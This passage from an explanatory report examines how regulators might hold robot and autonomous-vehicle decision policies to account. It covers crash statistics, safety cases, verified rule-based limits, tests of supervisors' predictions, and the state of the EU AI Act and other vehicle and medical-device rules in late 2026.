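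The calculation treats all crashes as equal. If the 20 extra crashes only dent bumpers and the hidden fault affects children getting off a bus, the company should compare injuries instead. The calculation also assumes that someone knows the numbers. A fleet operator could estimate p and L from its past faults, and estimate d by planting known faults in both planners and asking reviewers to find them. To estimate c, it would have to make a serious effort to build a readable planner, then test it. The need to build and test one is the best argument for Rudin's weaker proposal, which would make companies measure the loss in performance that critics of a mandate usually assume.

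### Other conditions a regulator could set

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with statistics about results and mathematical guarantees as ways to hold an AI system accountable. A regulator could also ask for a safety case, or for proof that supervisors can predict what the robot will do.

Statistics are the most direct evidence of whether a robot is safe. On its website, Waymo compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers, and its researchers have published similar comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. Peer review helps check the method, but the company still supplies the mileage and most of the crash records. The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain, because many minor crashes go unreported. A fair comparison also has to cover the same kinds of streets and weather for both.

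A low crash total can hide a serious fault. Suppose human drivers would have 400 crashes over a certain distance and a robot fleet has 200. If a fault near school buses adds two more, the total is 202, still about half the human figure. Chance could easily move the total by 28 in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra two. To find the fault, a regulator would have to think to ask for separate figures for school buses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics also can't settle who was to blame for a particular decision, and that statistics suit problems where society can accept waiting for some harm to happen.

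A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a delivery robot is safe on the pavements of one district in daylight. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as "the robot stops for people lying on the ground", and supports each with tests, records or proofs. Readable rules can be part of the evidence, and if a policy has none, the developer has to explain what other evidence replaces them.

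This flexibility is useful, but the developer chooses the claims and the evidence. Uber's risk assessment before the Tempe crash was poor, and a longer document based on the same assessment wouldn't have helped. An outside assessor should therefore be able to add claims and try to disprove them. For the car that slows in the rain, the assessor might add the claim that it brakes for a nonexistent vehicle at most once in 100,000 miles, and ask for the logs.

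Engineers can also put verified limits around an opaque policy, as with a shield. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a way to derive such limits from traffic law. A language model, guided by a classification of legal provisions, identifies which provisions apply to a scene and what they require of the car. The researchers used the results in an onboard monitor that checks in real time whether a driving system complies. They note that a car may sometimes have good reason to break a rule briefly, so future systems will need more flexible limits.

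Limits like these come with explanations that a court can understand. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, notes that rule-based and logic-based systems already work with legal concepts. It also describes a language model that explains that a car is waiting at a red light because a sign forbids turning right on red. Such an explanation may still misstate the reasons for the model's decision, whereas a system that enforces a hard limit can report the exact rule it applied.

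A verified limit would probably have been the best protection against Waymo's original school-bus fault. A separate program can keep the car stopped while the bus's stop arm is out, without any explanation of the planner's decision to move. But the program has to detect the arm, and it only protects against dangers that someone has stated formally. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call guarantees the gold standard where they are possible, but add that most situations are too hard to formalise.

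Finally, a regulator could set a minimum score for how well supervisors predict the robot's behavior. For example, trained staff might have to take over in at least 90% of the situations the robot can't handle, and in no more than 10% of those it can. This tests whether explanations do what they are meant to do, and leaves the company free to choose the method. The test has to be fairly large, because if supervisors respond correctly in 90 of 100 failures, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The requirement suits surgical robots, drones and cars with a safety driver, but it can't protect the passengers of a driverless car that no one is supervising.

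### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main rules for cars, medical devices or police systems in the EU, Britain or the United States requires a robot's decision rules to be readable. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out its scope, which includes any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Three of its articles concern explanation and control of the systems it classes as high-risk:

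- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation that uses a system to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider has to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

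A company could try to meet Articles 13 and 86 with a post-hoc explanation of an opaque policy. Neither article explicitly requires the explanation to be faithful, which is the same gap Rudin found in data-protection law.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

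The regulation did not change Article 86, but the right in that article covers only systems on the list of sensitive uses. The provisions that class those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so people will probably struggle to use the right before then. The passenger with the broken wrist couldn't use it even after that date, because ordinary driving isn't on the list.

Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to cars, trains and civil aircraft, because existing safety laws for each sector already cover them. Articles 13, 14 and 86 are not among those provisions. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into the sector laws later.

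The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, which probably affects many delivery and patrol robots. The European Commission has to add requirements for machinery based on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the Act, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes a more limited mechanism to reduce overlap for them. The Commission can waive particular duties where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

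For police robots, much depends on whether the Commission counts their functions as high-risk law enforcement. According to Legal 500, it had not adopted its final guidelines on classification by 20 November 2026. Under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved in the decision. If the final version keeps this position, having a guard approve every alert without looking won't exempt a security robot from the Act, though it might weaken people's rights under data-protection law. A supplier also couldn't avoid the Act by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms while advertising them.

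If a model was on the market before the new rules apply, its maker can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include police robots, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For learned policies, a lot will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a company could replace most of what its robot has learned and still treat the robot as the old model.

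Other rules also ask for information, oversight or results:

| Rule | Information | Oversight | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A recorder logs when the system is on and when it asks the driver to take over | The driver must be able to take back control | The system must not cause collisions that it could reasonably foresee and prevent |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies must share safety data, and inspectors can investigate incidents | A company is responsible for how the car drives | Cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
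| US federal vehicle law | Companies must report certain crashes and answer the regulator's questions | No general duty to supervise a driverless car | Cars must meet safety standards, and makers must repair dangerous defects |
| US, British and Canadian principles for medical devices that use machine learning | Makers should communicate a device's purpose, performance and, when available, its logic | Makers should consider how well people and the device work together | Makers should test the device under clinically relevant conditions |

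The medical principles are guidance, not law, and the words "when available" allow for devices whose logic their makers cannot describe. The British act, which the government is still bringing into force, sets a standard for results and lets companies decide how to meet it. Work on a broader UN regulation for automated driving has centred on safety cases and audits of manufacturers.

US federal regulators mostly act after deployment. Car makers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve a driving policy before it goes on the road. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain its cars' decisions around school buses only after there was reason to suspect a fault. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which AI systems are held to the standard of explanation that applies to people.

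The delayed European standards, which will define sufficient transparency under Article 13, are the most immediate chance to strengthen the requirements. They could require makers to change one factor at a time in a set of recorded scenes and report how often the robot's explanation correctly predicts what it does. Either a readable or an opaque policy could meet that requirement, as long as its explanations were accurate and not merely plausible.
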